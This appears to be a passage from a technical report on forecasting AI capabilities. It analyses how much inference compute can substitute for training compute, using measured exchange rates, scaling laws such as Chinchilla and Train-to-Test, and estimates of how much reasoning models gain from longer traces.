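Adding the trade-off to his model made his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier. He attributed a similar shift, six years, to AI systems speeding up research and economic growth before full automation. Among the forecasts described here, his gives the clearest estimate of how much the omission could matter, but the estimate depends on assumptions about the trade-off that no one could test at the scale in question. It also concerns the automation of work, so it doesn't show how much a benchmark forecast would have changed.

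### The 2025 AI Digest survey

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had released o1 and announced o3, and anyone who followed AI knew that models could raise their scores by reasoning for longer. A survey by AI Digest from around that time shows how well people predicted benchmark scores once they had this information. It had 421 participants, and Epoch AI published an analysis of the results. The first column of the table includes o3's scores where they were available:

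| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

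The survey's forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, so the error on MATH did not recur. Some participants said they gave high forecasts for software and research tasks because these tasks were well suited to reasoning models, so they were considering inference compute at least indirectly.

The largest miss was on Cybench, at 20 points. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen participants and suggested two causes. Some participants hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and had assumed the benchmark would be hard. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. Neither cause has much to do with the amount of compute per question.

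The comparison with 2021 has limits because a group like AI Digest's participants might have done better than Hypermind's forecasters in 2021 as well. AI Digest found most of its participants through social media and its newsletter, and about three quarters reported professional or academic experience with AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, but that half was no more accurate overall than the rest.

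The scores that participants started from also mattered. On FrontierMath, o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Some participants still reasoned from the older SWE-bench Verified score of 55%, which o3 had raised to 71.7%. A survey that closed before OpenAI announced o3 might have produced a miss more like the one on MATH.

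Participants could forecast accurately without separating the effects of training and inference compute, because a trend in the best published scores includes the growth of both. Extending the trend works as long as both keep growing at about their past rates. If laboratories start to increase inference compute much faster or slower than before, forecasters need to know how much of one kind of compute can replace the other.

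## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

A model can match the score of another that was trained with more compute if it uses more inference compute on each question. On a plot with logarithmic axes for training and inference compute, the combinations that give the same score form an equal-performance curve. The exchange rate is the steepness of that curve, or how many orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute replace one OOM of training compute. At a rate of 1, a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute has to use ten times as much on each question. At a rate of 1.5 the factor is about 32, and at 2 it is 100.

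### Reading the rate off data

The direct method takes two models with different training compute and tests each at several inference budgets. The researcher picks a target score and notes how much inference compute each model needs to reach it. With T for training compute and I for inference compute:

exchange rate = log10(I of the smaller run / I of the larger run) / log10(T of the larger run / T of the smaller run)

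If the tests don't reach a common score, the researcher can use slopes instead. Over a short range, the score is roughly a + b × log10(T) + c × log10(I), where T is training compute and I is inference compute. Cutting training compute by one OOM lowers the score by b points, and recovering those points takes b/c OOM of inference compute, so the exchange rate is b/c. If ten times the training compute adds 15 points and ten times the inference compute adds 10, the rate is 1.5.

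Many published comparisons count tokens instead of FLOP, which overstates the rate because a model with more training compute is usually larger. If parameters and data grow in equal proportion, a model with ten times the training compute is 3.2 times as large and takes 3.2 times as much compute per token. A smaller model that needs 15 times as many tokens to match it therefore needs only about 4.7 times as many FLOP. The rate is 0.68 when measured in FLOP, compared with 1.18 in tokens, where both figures are orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training compute.

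### Why the curve is L-shaped

The rate holds only over part of the curve. Every way of using inference compute has a ceiling, so with training compute on the horizontal axis, the curve is almost vertical at the left. On MATH, for example, a majority vote over 256 answers from Minerva 8B scored slightly below a single answer from the 62B model. Voting had nearly converged by then, so more answers would probably never have closed the gap. In the formula above, c approaches zero near the ceiling, so b/c grows without limit.

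An equal-performance curve should use the best method at each budget, because a longer trace can lower the score where parallel sampling would raise it, as *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the common methods on eight open models and four reasoning datasets. No method was best in every case, but performance kept rising with the budget when each type of model used the best method for it.

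At the other end, the curve flattens because extra training can't push inference compute below some minimum. A model has to write at least a short answer, and a model of a given size can learn only so much. In the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss of a model with N parameters can't fall below E + A/N^α, however much text its developer trains it on. Below some size, then, extra training can't make up for using less compute per token.

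### Fifteen for ten in Hex

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play it using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. The size of that tree determines much of the inference compute, and a tester can change it after training. Jones trained with trees of 64 nodes and tested with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

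Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during the training runs and had them play one another, 1,024 games per pair. The results gave each snapshot an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts each one's chance of winning. Jones then found the combinations of training and inference compute that were just enough to reach a given rating on the largest board, nine cells by nine. These combinations lay on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Ten times more training compute cut the inference compute needed by a factor of about 15, so each order of magnitude of training compute replaced log10(15), or 1.18, orders of magnitude of inference compute, until the search had shrunk to a single node.

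Jones had expected inference compute to be much less effective than training compute, and was surprised that the two replaced each other so easily. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) attributes a higher rate to this experiment. It credits both Jones and an Epoch AI study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson with the estimate that matching 100 times as much training compute takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training. Jones's own figure is 15 times as much inference compute for each tenfold difference in training, which gives 225 times (15 × 15) for a hundredfold difference.

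Ord had cited the same two studies more loosely in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). There, one OOM of inference compute is worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training compute, the part of training in which a model learns to predict text. This puts the exchange rate between 1 and 2, a range that includes Jones's 1.18. The essay also suggests a rule of thumb:

effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of inference

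The difference between 225 and 1,000 grows when the figures are used to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, and concludes that replacing a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. With Jones's figure of 225, the same calculation gives an increase of about 50,000 times.

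Jones's Hex experiments were very different from language model training. The largest training runs used about 1e17 FLOP, roughly three million times less than GPT-3's, and Jones cautions that the smooth trends may be specific to a game with such simple rules.

### Five techniques

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) covers published evidence of the trade-off for five techniques. Two of them reduce inference compute per token: overtraining, which gives a small model extra training data, and pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network. The other three are tree search, repeated sampling and written reasoning steps, which use more inference compute to get a better answer.

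For each technique, they estimated how far a developer can move along the equal-performance curve before the marginal rate becomes worse than 6 to 1. The table gives these spans as Epoch AI reprinted them, and its last column divides the inference span by the training span.

| Technique | Training compute (OOM) | Inference compute (OOM) | Average exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
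| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |

They had no figure for written reasoning, because in 2023 a model either wrote out its steps or didn't, with no way to adjust how much it wrote. Their rule of thumb is that each technique saves about 1 OOM of one kind of compute by using somewhat more than 1 OOM extra of the other. For DeepMind's AlphaCode, they estimated that 1.5 OOM more inference compute would save 1 OOM of training compute. This matches the rate Ord later attributed to both studies.

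Villalobos and Atkinson single out tasks whose answers are easy to check, for example with unit tests or proof checkers, as the ones where inference compute can help the most. Sampling on these tasks has the worst average rate in the table, but it stays useful over 6 OOM of inference compute instead of 1.45, so it can replace a thousandfold difference in training compute instead of a tenfold one.

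Developers can also combine techniques. Villalobos and Atkinson confirmed that the savings from two techniques add up in at least some cases, but they expect combinations to save less than the full sum in general, because techniques that work in the same way interfere. Overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, for example, so using one reduces what the other can save. Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit for combinations at around 2 to 3 OOM, except where answers are easy to check. They also found that the spans change with scale. The span for tree search shrinks almost to zero as a player approaches perfect play, while the span for sampling with easily checked answers grows with the size of the model.

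How much a model can gain depends on where it already sits on these curves. GPT-3 and PaLM were neither pruned nor overtrained, and they normally gave one short answer, so their developers had room to either increase or reduce inference compute. A reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens per question has already used up part of the room for increases. Developers now routinely overtrain their models, which uses up part of the room for reductions too. Formulas such as those in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) are meant to optimise this choice.

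### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested the trade-off on 500 MATH problems. They gave extra inference compute to PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, either by having a version fine-tuned to correct mistakes write a series of revised answers, or by using a verifier that scored each step of a solution to guide a search. They compared this with a single greedy answer from a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data.

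They set the budgets so that both models used the same total compute, counting training and all the questions the model would ever answer. The larger model takes M = 14 times as much compute to train and M times as much for each answer. If the developer keeps the small model, the saving can go into inference. With R for the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens over the model's lifetime, the small model can multiply its inference compute by:

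M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

The 3 is the ratio of training compute to inference compute per token. If R is small, the model answers few questions, so each one gets a large share of the saving. The table applies the formula to the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested, assuming answers of equal length. The last column gives the exchange rate at which the two models would perform equally well.

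| R | Answers per question from the small model | Inference compute (one answer from the large model = 1) | Exchange rate at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

The true rate is lower than the last column's figure when the small model wins and higher when it loses.

The result depended on how hard the problems were. Snell and colleagues sorted them into five groups by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy problems, the small model with revisions still did better than the larger model at R = 22, where it used hardly more inference compute, so the exchange rate was close to zero. On harder problems the larger model often did better, especially at high R. In the hardest group, no method of using inference compute made much progress, so there was no useful exchange rate. They concluded that the two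 kinds of compute are not exchangeable one for one.

Several features of the design favour the small model. Snell and colleagues used the known correct answers to group problems by difficulty, then chose the best strategy for each group. They didn't count the compute used for this grouping, which took 2,048 attempts per problem, about eight times the largest budget in the table. The larger model had no votes, revisions or verifier, any of which would probably have raised its score. It also had no extra training data, although a developer with 14 times the training compute would normally use some of it to train on more data.

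*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) goes further, reporting that a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 when the search strategy was chosen to suit the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. By the 2N rule, the small model can generate about 400 answers with the compute the large model uses for one. But the problems in MATH-500 are mostly manageable, the verifier was a separate model that scored the steps, and the best strategy depended heavily on both the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

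### Benchmark results from 2026

Reasoning models made it possible to estimate the rate from ordinary benchmark results, because testers often run the same model at several levels of effort. In Ruiloba Portilla's grouped results, where each point averages the ten best scores, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

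The token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 OOM, but Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOM, which would be a factor of 25, and bases the summary of the findings on that figure. The corrected rate is close to Jones's 1.18, though the agreement means little because the two measurements are so different. Both 1.16 and 1.4 fit Villalobos and Atkinson's "somewhat more than 1".

The estimate is also imprecise. Each training band is half an OOM wide, so two models from bands one OOM apart may differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM in training compute, which alone allows rates from 0.8 to 2.3. For most closed models, the training compute is itself an estimate. The token counts cover whole benchmark runs. If each run went through the 198 questions once, the models with more training compute wrote about 560 tokens per question and those with less wrote about 8,100. The first figure is typical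 of a short worked answer and the second of a reasoning trace, so the comparison may partly be between older models and newer reasoning models.

Converting a rate measured in tokens to FLOP requires knowing model size. If model size had followed Hoffmann's rule, the rate in FLOP would be about 0.66, but developers have moved away from that rule and often don't publish parameter counts.

On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models in the next band up, a rate of about 1. Each group's scores level off, so the rate at 70% on GPQA Diamond doesn't apply to scores that the models with less training never reach.

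A comparison of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger used nine times as much training compute. They are mixture-of-experts models with 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters, so a token from the larger model takes only about 1.4 times as much compute, which makes token counts a reasonable proxy for FLOP.

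The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the gain from extra tokens varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, a tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each model's slope, meaning its gain per tenfold increase in tokens, comes from just two effort settings, so a single noisy score can change it a lot. If the SciCode figure is roughly right, though, the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on which model one starts from. Replacing a given amount of training compute takes about five times as many orders of magnitude of inference compute when calculated with the smaller model's slope as with the larger model's.

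### What changes the rate

The gpt-oss results fit the pattern Snell and colleagues found across difficulty levels. Ruiloba Portilla reports that the larger model tended to gain more per token on the harder benchmarks and the smaller one on the easier ones. A small model can catch up on problems it already nearly solves, where a large model has little left to gain. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) found the same on medical questions. Turning on reasoning improved smaller models by 15% to 20% and larger ones by 5% to 10%, with most of the gain in the first 256 tokens and little beyond 512.

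The amount of training compute that inference compute can replace depends on the kind of task as well as its difficulty. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of reasoning, rates each model separately at each effort level, all on one ability scale. Going from low to medium effort raised ability most on spatial and intuitive questions, by an average of 0.42 points. Going from medium to high raised it by only about 0.12 on those questions, but by 0.26 on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning. World-knowledge questions also gained little from that second step, as expected if a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. A rate measured on mathematics will therefore overstate how much training compute inference compute can replace on a test of recall.

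Newer models need fewer output tokens to reach a given score. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. That is a drop of 0.93 OOM in eight months, not much smaller than the 1.16 OOM estimated from Ruiloba Portilla's data for a tenfold difference in training compute. Comparing models from different dates can therefore mix the effect of release date with that of training compute. The cost of the run fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive.

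The rate also depends on how the training compute is used. Ord compared OpenAI's o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning, and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens for the same score. This gives an exchange rate of 0.5, less than half the estimates for training compute as a whole. Epoch AI objects that the evidence is limited, because the slopes were read off a few points on one company's charts, and that better training algorithms have probably raised the returns since.

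The exchange rate may not hold over large increases in inference compute. Ord's 0.7 rule implies that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla doubts this because scores level off within every band of training compute. Ord (2025) also says in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude, although he had earlier pointed out that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI without reaching a plateau. However, those two models were trained differently, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and inference compute. Testing whether gains continue over that range would require running a single model at inference budgets that differ by a factor of 10,000.

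## Scaling laws that include both training and inference compute

An exchange rate compares existing models. A scaling law with both kinds of compute as inputs could also predict the score of a model that nobody has trained yet, which is what a forecaster needs. Most attempts at such a law start from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla formula.

### The Chinchilla formula

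For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted these constants:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

For Gopher, the parameter term is about 0.05 and the data term 0.22, so most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Chinchilla's terms are 0.09 and 0.14, which add up to a lower total for about the same compute.

With these constants, the best parameter count N grows as training compute to the power 0.46, and the best number of training tokens D grows as training compute to the power 0.54. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, which was Chinchilla's ratio.

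The formula's constants are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, refitted the formula to 240 data points and got 2,085 instead of 411 for the constant in the data term, with a standard error of 1,293. The main conclusions seem more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that they hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

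The formula does not account for how people will use the model. Researchers have added inference to it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some add the compute used to serve users to the budget and treat answer quality as unaffected. Others model the score as rising with the inference compute used on each question.

### The cost of serving a model

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, took the first approach. They fixed a target loss and looked for the N and D that reach it with the least compute over the model's lifetime:

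lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed for users)

One of their examples is a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects users to need two trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with more data. Hoffmann's constants give roughly these figures:

| | 13B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
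| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8e22 | 5.6e22 |
| Compute for users (FLOP) | 5.2e22 | 2.8e22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 10.0e22 | 8.4e22 |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but reduces total compute by about a sixth. The saving depends on demand. If users need only 100 billion tokens, the best replacement for a 7B model is a 6B model trained on 18% more data, which is close to the model Chinchilla's rule would give.

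Counting money instead of FLOP strengthens the case for small models, because chips run far below their peak speed when they generate text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed 1% of peak speed for generating text and 50% for training. If a developer wants the quality of a 70B model and expects two trillion tokens of use, following Chinchilla's rule takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the choice that minimizes compute, but at those speeds it costs 36% more than the choice that minimizes cost.

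Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to test how far overtraining keeps reducing loss. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at the highest ratios they tried for the larger ones. But formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of further data. Even so, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in openly available models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, to about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

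This extension can help a forecaster guess which model a developer will build, but it can't explain why a model's score rises when more inference compute is used on each question.

### Samples as a third variable

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, from April 2026, took the second approach. Its law, called Train-to-Test or T², has three variables: parameters N, training tokens D and samples per question k. The aim is to find the combination with the best result under two separate limits:

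6 × N × D ≤ training budget

2 × N × k ≤ inference budget

The inference budget covers one token position across all k samples, so the compute for a whole question is that budget times the length of the answer in tokens. Because compute can't move between the training and inference budgets, a developer can use the law to choose which model to train for a given pair of budgets, but not to decide how large each budget should be.

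The researchers fitted the law in two forms. The loss-based form adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Loss here is the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over questions, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. When k = 1, the last term is constant and the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

The accuracy-based form predicts pass@k directly, in three steps:

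1. Predict the single-sample loss from N and D with the Chinchilla formula.
2. Convert that loss into a distribution of success rates across questions. The researchers used a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and let both its average and its spread depend on the loss.
3. Work out pass@k for each success rate and average over the distribution.

The spread matters because coverage rises more slowly when questions differ in difficulty than when all of them have the average success rate.

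### Why a smaller model wins when many samples are planned

If a developer halves the size of a model while keeping the training and inference compute budgets fixed, each training token and each inference sample takes half as much compute. The budgets then cover twice as many tokens and twice as many samples. In the loss-based form, the parameter term gets worse, while the data and sample terms improve.

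If the model were always going to answer once, the sample term would drop out and the best size would be Chinchilla's. With the sample term included, setting the derivative with respect to model size to zero gives:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β + γ × G/k^γ

The last term is the extra benefit of drawing more samples. It makes the right side larger, so the left side must be larger too, which means a smaller N.

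One of the T² experiments has budgets of 2.56e19 FLOP for training and 2e9 FLOP per token for inference. With these budgets, a model with 901 million parameters gets 4.7 billion training tokens and about one sample per question. A model with 37 million parameters gets 115 billion training tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter, and 27 samples per question. If the large model solves a question 20% of the time, the small one can match it with a success rate of 0.9% per sample, because it gets 24 times as many tries. Extra training data improves the success rate of each try. Raising the small model's rate from 0.5% to 1% raises its chance of solving the question within 24 samples from 11% to 21%.

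### Tests on small models

The researchers used 85 existing checkpoints (saved states of models during or after training) and trained 21 overtrained ones. The models had 5 million to 901 million parameters. When the researchers fitted the law to the 85 and predicted the other 21, the loss-based form was off by 2.8% and the accuracy-based form by 8.4%. Both forms predicted somewhat better performance than the models achieved, as Sardana and colleagues' finding about fits without overtrained models would suggest.

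They then compared the best overtrained model with the best Chinchilla-style model under the two budgets above. The overtrained model won on all eight tasks. These are five of the results, with model sizes in brackets:

| Task | Overtrained model | Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Short reasoning problems | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
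| Simple facts | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

The models compared in the last two rows almost always fail, including the winners. Scores on these multiple-choice tests are far below chance because the researchers measured the probability that a model would write the exact text of the correct answer without seeing the options. They calculated pass@k from that probability instead of drawing samples. The answers were only a few words long, so the experiment doesn't cover written reasoning.

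Developers rarely release a model straight after this first stage of training, so the researchers also fine-tuned every checkpoint on the three tasks that have training questions. Overtrained models still did better, but the optimal amount of overtraining under the law was somewhat lower. On SciQ, the overtrained model scored more than five times as high before fine-tuning, but only 66.8% against 57.6% after fine-tuning on just the answers. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) had already found that heavy overtraining can make a model adapt less well to new tasks.

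Nicholas Roberts, the first author, gave a commercial example in the Snorkel AI talk *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026). Liquid AI trained the 350-million-parameter model LFM2.5-350M on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. The same training compute could train a 22-billion-parameter model at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Roberts said that the small model falls close to the T² forecast. This only weakly supports the law, since a developer who only wanted a model that is cheap to serve would also overtrain it.

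### When training changes the return on samples

In the loss-based form of T², going from 10 samples to 100 lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, however well trained. Other evidence suggests that the effects of training and sampling depend on each other. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate curve against training compute for each number of samples, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the exponent on training compute rose from 0.121 with one sample to 0.375 with the largest number. Increasing training compute tenfold therefore cut the reducible part of the negative log of pass@k by 24% with one sample and by 58% with the largest number.

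Levi's solvable linear model shows how such an interaction can arise. It replaces the language model with a learner that predicts a number from a list of features:

1. Each question has a true average answer, and individual draws of the answer scatter around it. On hard questions they scatter widely.
2. The learner sees one draw for each training question and fits a linear formula to them.
3. On a test question, the learner makes one prediction and the tester takes k fresh draws. The learner succeeds if any draw lands close enough to its prediction.

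In this model, the randomness comes from the question, whereas in repeated sampling it comes from the language model. Levi shows that this difference changes the constants but not the exponents.

A question can defeat many tries because its draws scatter so widely that few land near any given number. It can also do so because the learner's prediction is wrong, so that draws around the true answer seldom reach it. More training fixes only the wrong predictions. For large k, the share of questions still unsolved is roughly:

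failure rate = P × k^(−h) + Q × k^(−g)

The exponent h depends on how common very hard questions are, and training can't change it. The exponent g grows as the learner's error shrinks. The term that falls more slowly dominates, so the curve has the smaller of the two exponents. Training steepens the curve until g exceeds h, and after that the curve's exponent stays at h.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute is not constant under these conditions. Suppose further training raises the exponent from 0.3 to 0.6 and changes nothing else. The less trained model then needs 100 samples to match the better one's 10, and 10,000 to match its 100. The same gap in training therefore equals one order of magnitude of inference compute in the first case and two in the second. Levi accordingly advises putting compute into training while it still raises the exponent, and into more samples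 once the exponent has levelled off.

Levi found the predicted pattern, a slope that rises with training and then flattens, in an image-labelling experiment and in a small language model trained on up to 6,309 GSM8K solutions written by a larger model. Large language models may behave differently. The theory treats question difficulty as fixed, but Levi notes that a stronger model may in effect make a task simpler. Brown and colleagues also found that models from one family need a roughly fixed multiple of each other's samples, which fits a constant rate better than a changing one.

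### Splitting a budget between training and inference

Epoch AI used the exchange rate to argue that AI laboratories should spend similar amounts of compute on training a model and on all the inference needed to serve it. Suppose a laboratory spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, and the exchange rate is 1. It could increase training compute to 10 units, cut inference compute to 10 and deliver the same quality with 20 units in total instead of 101.

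The best split follows from a simple formula for the score. Let T be training compute, I inference compute and C their fixed total:

score = a × log(T) + b × log(I), with T + I = C

Moving a small amount of compute x from inference to training gains a × x/T and loses b × x/I, apart from a constant factor that is the same for both. At the best split the gain equals the loss, so a/T = b/I. The shares are therefore:

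training share = a/(a + b)

inference share = b/(a + b)

The ratio a/b is the exchange rate. At a rate of 1.5, training gets 60% of the compute and inference gets 40%. Most measurements so far fall between 0.5 and 2, which gives training between a third and two thirds of the compute. One share is more than ten times the other only if the rate is above 10 or below 0.1.

Small errors in how compute is split between training and inference have little effect. At a rate of 1.5, an even split is equivalent to using the best split but losing 2% of the budget. Putting 90% into training is equivalent to losing 27%.

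The number of questions does not affect the best split between training and inference compute. If users ask Q questions, each gets I/Q of the inference compute I, and dividing by Q lowers the score by the same amount for every split. This holds only if Q is fixed and known in advance, but developers have to choose a training budget before they know the demand.

The formula also assumes that training and inference compute can still be traded off against each other, though only near the chosen split. A laboratory that has already exhausted the ways to reduce its inference compute might be right to use most of its compute on inference.

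Finally, the calculation assumes that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. If the prices differ, the shares describe spending rather than FLOP. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run 50 times less efficiently when generating text than in training. On that assumption, and with equally priced chips, spending 60% of a budget on training and 40% on inference would buy 75 times as many FLOP for training as for inference.

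### Coverage, accuracy and scale

T², Schaeffer and colleagues' curves and Levi's model all predict pass@k, which equals accuracy only with a perfect verifier. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much the choice of selection method matters for recent models. Five low-cost reasoning models each wrote three programs for 100 contest problems, which gives 500 sets of programs. The table compares ways of choosing from the same sets with a single attempt:

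| Method | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| The model picks one of three programs | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first available program if the model returns no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public example tests | 453 |

The last three rows have the same coverage, so a scaling law that predicts coverage would give all three the same forecast. One of the methods did worse than a single attempt.

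The advice to use a smaller model with more samples doesn't automatically apply to commercial models either. On 60 competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% with one answer and 86.7% when it generated three and picked one, which cost $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% with one answer for $0.103 per problem. These models differ in much more than size and training data, so the result doesn't refute T², but a forecaster who followed the advice here would have chosen the less accurate and more expensive option.

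The fitted laws also have no term for the length of a reasoning trace, although current models use extra inference compute mainly by reasoning for longer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive formulas for both longer reasoning and repeated sampling, but from a theoretical model that treats reasoning as a random walk between skills. T² also omits reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law for dividing training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and finds that the share for reinforcement learning should grow with the budget. Some of its models have only 20 million parameters.

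Scaling laws fitted to small models can be very inaccurate for larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues' curve for one sample per problem on GSM8K levels off at about 14%, however much compute goes into training. Three years earlier, PaLM had scored 56.5% with one answer per problem, though it used different training data and a prompt that asked for written steps. Even within the Pythia family, Schaeffer and colleagues' predictions were reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's training compute. The T² forecasts extend to 1e25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of the largest training run they are based on. Grok 4's training run used 50 times as much as 1e25 FLOP.

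## How much of the progress since 2024 came from inference compute

The reasoning models released since late 2024 combine reinforcement learning with much longer reasoning traces. Forecasters need to separate the effects of the two because a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all the model's answers, but pays for each long trace separately. Suppose a score rises 20 points in a year, 5 from better training and 15 from traces 30 times as long. Forecasting another 20 points next year assumes that traces grow 30-fold again, to 900 times their original length. Repeating the gain the year after would require traces 27,000 times the original length. If traces stop growing, a better forecast for next year is 5 points.

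### The gain expressed as training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg made an early estimate in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They asked how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model built from it. The multiple is called the compute-equivalent gain, and they calculated it in three steps:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-curve from training compute to benchmark score.
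2. Find the reasoning model's score on the curve and read off the corresponding compute.
3. Divide by the compute that the developer actually used to train the ordinary model.

For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9. Gains for other model pairs and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed almost all of the gain.

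Ho and Berg split the gain using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without a long trace. They assumed it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. When long traces are switched off, its gain over the older model is then due to the training, and dividing the full gain by this smaller one gives the part due to longer traces. The two parts were roughly equal. Because they multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

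Ho and Berg acknowledge that the gains from training and inference can't be cleanly separated. Even with long reasoning traces off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers. Switching the traces on multiplies the tokens by another 10 to 20. The S-curve is also doubtful because it attributes all the improvement within a model family to compute, although newer models also have better training methods. This makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates the extra compute needed to explain a high score, and the true gain may be larger than tenfold.

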